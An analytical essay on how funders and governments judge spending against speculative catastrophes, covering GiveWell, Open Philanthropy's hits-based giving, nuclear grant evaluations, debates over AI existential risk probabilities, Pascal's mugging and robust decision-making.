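The charity evaluator GiveWell at first avoided such estimates. GiveWell's *Our Criteria* (2012) required strong evidence that a charity had improved people's lives, and kept more speculative work in a separate project called GiveWell Labs. Measured outcomes let a funder check its own forecasts. GiveWell now thinks that New Incentives, which pays Nigerian families to vaccinate their children, was about twice as cost-effective as it first estimated. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, researchers compared children born at different times relative to local bed net distributions, and GiveWell concluded that the nets had cut the risk of child death by about 25%. It found grants for advising governments harder to judge. A speaker in GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026) calls such systematic reviews "extremely rare" among funders.

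Karnofsky (2012), then GiveWell's co-executive director, had no measured outcomes to use when donors asked about the Singularity Institute, a charity that wanted to ensure that the first superhuman AI would have goals compatible with human interests. He examined its arguments and competence instead. He thought the Institute assumed without good reason that advanced AI would pursue its own goals, when such an AI might work like a mapping program that suggests a route and leaves the driver to choose. He also thought that complicated plans usually fail without feedback, and that the Institute had passed up chances to prove itself on something outsiders could judge, such as a commercially useful invention. He also cited the theft of $118,803 from the Institute in 2009, when its budget was $541,080.

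Karnofsky declined to recommend the Institute, although he considered reducing existential risk a promising cause. The Institute's director replied that his complaints were generally either correct or ones the Institute had not yet answered clearly. AI companies have since built agents as well as tools. This weakens one of Karnofsky's objections but doesn't show that the Institute would have spent the money well.

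Four years later Open Philanthropy, which grew out of GiveWell Labs, made the case for "hits-based giving". It would fund projects that were more than 90% likely to fail if success would do enough good. It regarded a $1 million grant that was certain to prevent 500 early deaths as no better than one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. The precedents it cited included the Rockefeller Foundation's support for the crop research behind the Green Revolution and Katharine McCormick's funding of the contraceptive pill. Open Philanthropy conceded that famous successes may be a biased sample.

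This policy is hard to test even when successes are visible. If each grant has a 10% chance of a hit, there is a 12% chance that twenty in a row will fail, so a long run of failures is weak evidence about the funder's judgment. Testing is harder still when the goal is to prevent a catastrophe, because the funder may never learn which grant succeeded, whereas a new contraceptive is there for anyone to see.

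The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, has since become slightly more cautious. Its *Hits-Based Giving* says that the foundation's estimates are probably too optimistic more often than too pessimistic, and that the foundation doesn't fund a project if it is unsure what success would look like. *Hits-Based Giving* also lists disappointments, including advocacy for pandemic preparedness that failed to win most of the funding it sought.

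Open Philanthropy's staff attach forecasts to their grants. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, counted 2,850 forecasts, of which staff had scored 743 as true or false. The average Brier score was 0.217, slightly better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. Events that staff had called more than 90% likely happened slightly more than half the time, though there were only eight of these. The person who made a forecast usually also scored it, so the scoring may have been generous. Many of the forecasts were about matters such as whether a grantee would hire analysts within three months. A good score on these shows that staff understand their grantees, but not that the grants make a catastrophe less likely.

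### What evaluators measure instead

Suppose a programme cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 0.9%. The chance of no catastrophe rises from 99% to 99.1%, so if none occurs, the odds that the programme worked rise by a factor of only 1.001. Evaluators therefore measure earlier steps, such as reports written, people trained or treaties signed, and rely on an argument that these steps reduce the danger.

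The MacArthur Foundation's work on nuclear risk shows that a program can make progress on intermediate steps while its goals remain distant. The foundation made 228 grants worth $100.8 million between 2014 and 2020, hoping for a more stable system of nuclear agreements by 2025 and a negotiated agreement on weapons-usable material by 2030. Its evaluator, ORS Impact, found that grantees had developed credible policies, kept diplomatic conversations going and contributed to some national decisions. But the number of nuclear weapons had hardly changed, and the system of agreements was considerably weaker than in 2015. ORS Impact saw no clear path from the grants to the goals, and the foundation decided to stop making nuclear grants in 2023.

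The agreements might have weakened even more without the grants, so this doesn't show whether the grants failed or reduced the risk. The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges* page nevertheless says the evaluation found a "significant impact" towards reducing the risk from nuclear weapons, which is a stronger claim than the listed findings support. The foundation's *nuclear challenges capstone evaluation and learning synthesis*, which covers a final $30 million of grants, reports mostly on the health of the field, including the diversity of its organisations and their success in finding new funders.

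The same firm had evaluated 128 nuclear grants by the Hewlett Foundation, worth $24.7 million. ORS Impact's *The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation's Nuclear Security Initiative* (2015) explains that the evaluators chose not to test for success or failure, because outside events can decide whether a policy succeeds, and instead asked where the foundation had made a difference. They credited it with helping to build the campaign for New START, a 2010 arms treaty between the United States and Russia, and with a code of conduct for companies that sell nuclear reactors. The evidence came partly from 35 interviews, but 26 were with grantees, funders, advisers or the foundation's own staff, who had reasons to think well of the work.

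Small speculative grants are no easier to judge. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) searched for public information about 23 grants totaling $803,650. Eleven had gone at least as well as expected and six had gone worse. For the other six, which received 36% of the money, Sempere found too little information to tell. One successful grant paid for AI safety videos, and their average audience rose from about 20,000 to 107,000. Sempere points out that the grant's value depends on whether the videos produce researchers or donors, or change society more broadly, and nobody had measured that.

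### Who has to justify what

Private funders can bet on estimates that most people reject, because they are spending their own money. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments can't. Their main example is a ban on releasing powerful AI models for anyone to download and modify. To prevent a speculative harm, it would impose large costs on some people and companies, who could reasonably reject the estimates behind it. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore put the burden of proof on whoever wants the restriction, and recommend policies that would do more good than harm even if the risk were negligible.

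Price instead puts the burden of proof on those who dismiss a risk. Under his principle of "big bang, low bar", the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He criticises a *Nature* editorial that dismissed talk of an AI "doomsday" as fearmongering because, he argues, the journal could not have had the expertise to be so sure. Price suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten humanity. Even the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is 38,000 times that limit.

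Price disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor partly because they have different decisions in mind. In the break-even formula, the probability needed to justify a response falls as the potential loss grows and rises with the cost of the response. If the loss would be $10 trillion, a $10 million research project that would cut the risk by a hundredth breaks even at a probability of 0.01%, while a $1 trillion ban that would halve the risk breaks even only at 20%. Price mostly argues that people should take the danger seriously, while Narayanan and Kapoor mostly argue against restrictions. One of Price's examples supports them, since criminal courts demand strong proof because convicting an innocent person does so much harm.

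But Narayanan and Kapoor would object to the ban even if the sum favoured it, because people who reject the probabilities have no reason to accept the sum. People exposed to the danger could equally ask AI companies for reasons, acceptable to everyone, why the risk is small enough to impose on them. Narayanan and Kapoor treat unrestricted development as the default, so the companies don't have to answer. They also say that restrictions would probably increase existential risk. A commenter on their essay replies that if forecasts are so unreliable, they can't be confident of this either, and that policies should also help if the risk is high.

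Sarma and colleagues, writing for the research organisation RAND, describe the risks of acting too early and too late. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, the harm will be obvious. If it arrives in 2050, governments that started early will still have useful experts and tests. But badly designed rules can favour large companies over small ones and discourage research. Nobody can count the inventions that were never pursued, so excessive caution can be as hard to evaluate as a prevented catastrophe.

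### Pascal's mugging

As *L* grows in the break-even formula, the required probability approaches zero. Someone who values all the people who might ever live could then justify almost any expense by citing a risk of extinction. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after a story in which a stranger demands a man's wallet and promises a reward so large that even a tiny chance that the stranger is honest seems to justify handing it over.

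Price accepts that his principle is open to this objection if the probabilities are tiny, and says people would then have to rely on the expertise of those raising the alarm. But he answers that the claimed probabilities for AI are far from tiny. This is a good answer for anyone who accepts the XPT's estimates, because people insure against dangers less likely than 0.38%. It won't persuade Narayanan and Kapoor, who think even the superforecasters may be overestimating the risk enormously.

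Price's answer also applies better to the danger than to any particular attempt to prevent it. If the risk is 3% and a grant would cut it by one part in a million, the chance that the grant prevents the disaster is 3 in 100 million. Karnofsky faced such a case when some supporters told him that the Singularity Institute deserved money even if it had only a tiny chance of success. He rejected this argument as a form of Pascal's mugging, and noted that the Institute's most prominent figures rejected it too.

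A very large loss also magnifies mistakes about whether an action raises or lowers the risk. If a restriction increases the danger, *r* is negative, and the larger the stakes, the worse the restriction looks. The mugger's argument works only if the victim has some reason to think that paying is more likely to help than to harm.

Under Narayanan and Kapoor's rule, a government would reject the mugger's story because a reasonable person can reject it. But the government would also reject a true warning about a danger that gives no evidence in advance, since the public could not tell the two apart. A government that follows the rule accepts this risk to avoid acting on frightening stories that turn out to be false.

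### Planning for several futures

Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments use forecasts as scenarios rather than look for one correct date or probability. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without agreeing on how likely it is, and agencies could prepare for very rapid AI progress in the same way. Each plan should name observations that would prompt its reconsideration. For example, a government that expects slow progress should review that assumption if AI completes software projects lasting several weeks by itself, or if it largely automates more than half of AI research.

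These triggers are meant to reopen a decision, not to set off a response automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and other milestones that once seemed remarkable, but none of them alone changed policy dramatically. Sarma and colleagues conclude that people can't specify in advance which thresholds will matter or how to respond to them. The drawback is that, without an automatic response, a government can keep postponing action.

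They also want monitoring that can detect a break in a trend, not only extrapolate it. Yearly reports may be too slow, so they suggest tracking several measures at once, including private tests and the share of AI research done by AI. The companies can measure this share best, but each has commercial reasons to keep it secret unless the others disclose theirs.

The right signal also depends on the policy. Sarma and colleagues say that security measures should start once a dangerous ability exists, even if no company has released it, while help for workers can start after actual job losses. But a government has to build the retraining schemes and set aside the money years earlier.

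In robust decision-making, planners compare how each option would do in many possible futures and look for one that does acceptably in all of them, even if it is the best in none. An option's regret in a given future is how much worse it does than the best option for that future. One common rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest.

Suppose the programme described at the start cost $5 billion instead of $1 billion, and the chance of the catastrophe is either 0.01% or 1%. A third option is to spend $0.5 billion on preparation and monitoring, and start the full programme only if there is a warning. Because it starts later, the programme would cut the risk by 9% instead of 10%.

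| Option | Gain if the chance is 0.01% | Gain if the chance is 1% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | $5 billion |
| Start the full programme now | −$4.9 billion | $5 billion | $4.9 billion |
| Prepare, then wait for a warning | −$0.5 billion | $3.5 billion | $1.5 billion |

Preparing and waiting is the robust choice, but it costs $0.5 billion more than doing nothing if the danger is small, and gains $1.5 billion less than acting now if the danger is large. This assumes that a large danger would come with a warning. Without one, the full programme never starts, and the largest regret from preparing and waiting rises to $5.5 billion, the highest of the three options.

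The rule doesn't remove the need for probabilities either. If planners add a future in which the chance is 10%, acting now gains $95 billion and waiting gains $84.5 billion. Waiting then has a regret of $10.5 billion, and acting now becomes the robust choice. Someone has to decide whether 10% is plausible enough to include, which brings back much of the original disagreement. Robust planning is most useful when the same preparations would help in nearly every future. Sarma and colleagues argue that this is true of technical expertise and independent testing of AI, but they acknowledge that many of these preparations will come too late if some AI company leaders are right about the next few years.

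### Forecasts that change what they predict

Forecasts can also affect the events they describe. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a regular rate. The industry adopted it as a target, and Gordon Moore called it more or less self-fulfilling, since companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep pace. Predictions of rapid AI progress may attract money and talent that speed it up, or alarm governments into slowing it down.

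Acting on a forecast can change the outcome, which makes later scores hard to interpret. Suppose one forecaster gives a catastrophe a 10% chance and another gives it 1%. The government believes the first and acts, which reduces the chance to 1%, and the catastrophe doesn't happen. The squared errors are 0.01 and 0.0001, so the second forecaster scores better even if the first was exactly right about the danger without action.

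Sometimes no single forecast can be correct, because the forecast changes what the government does. Suppose the chance of a disaster is 10% without government action and 1% with it, and the government acts only if the published forecast is above 5%. A forecast of 10% then lowers the chance to 1%, and a forecast of 1% leaves it at 10%. Forecasters can avoid this by giving a separate number for each policy, but only the number for the policy the government chooses can be scored. For AI, even the case without government action is hard to define. As another commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay points out, companies would still try to make their systems controllable, because customers want products that do what they ask.
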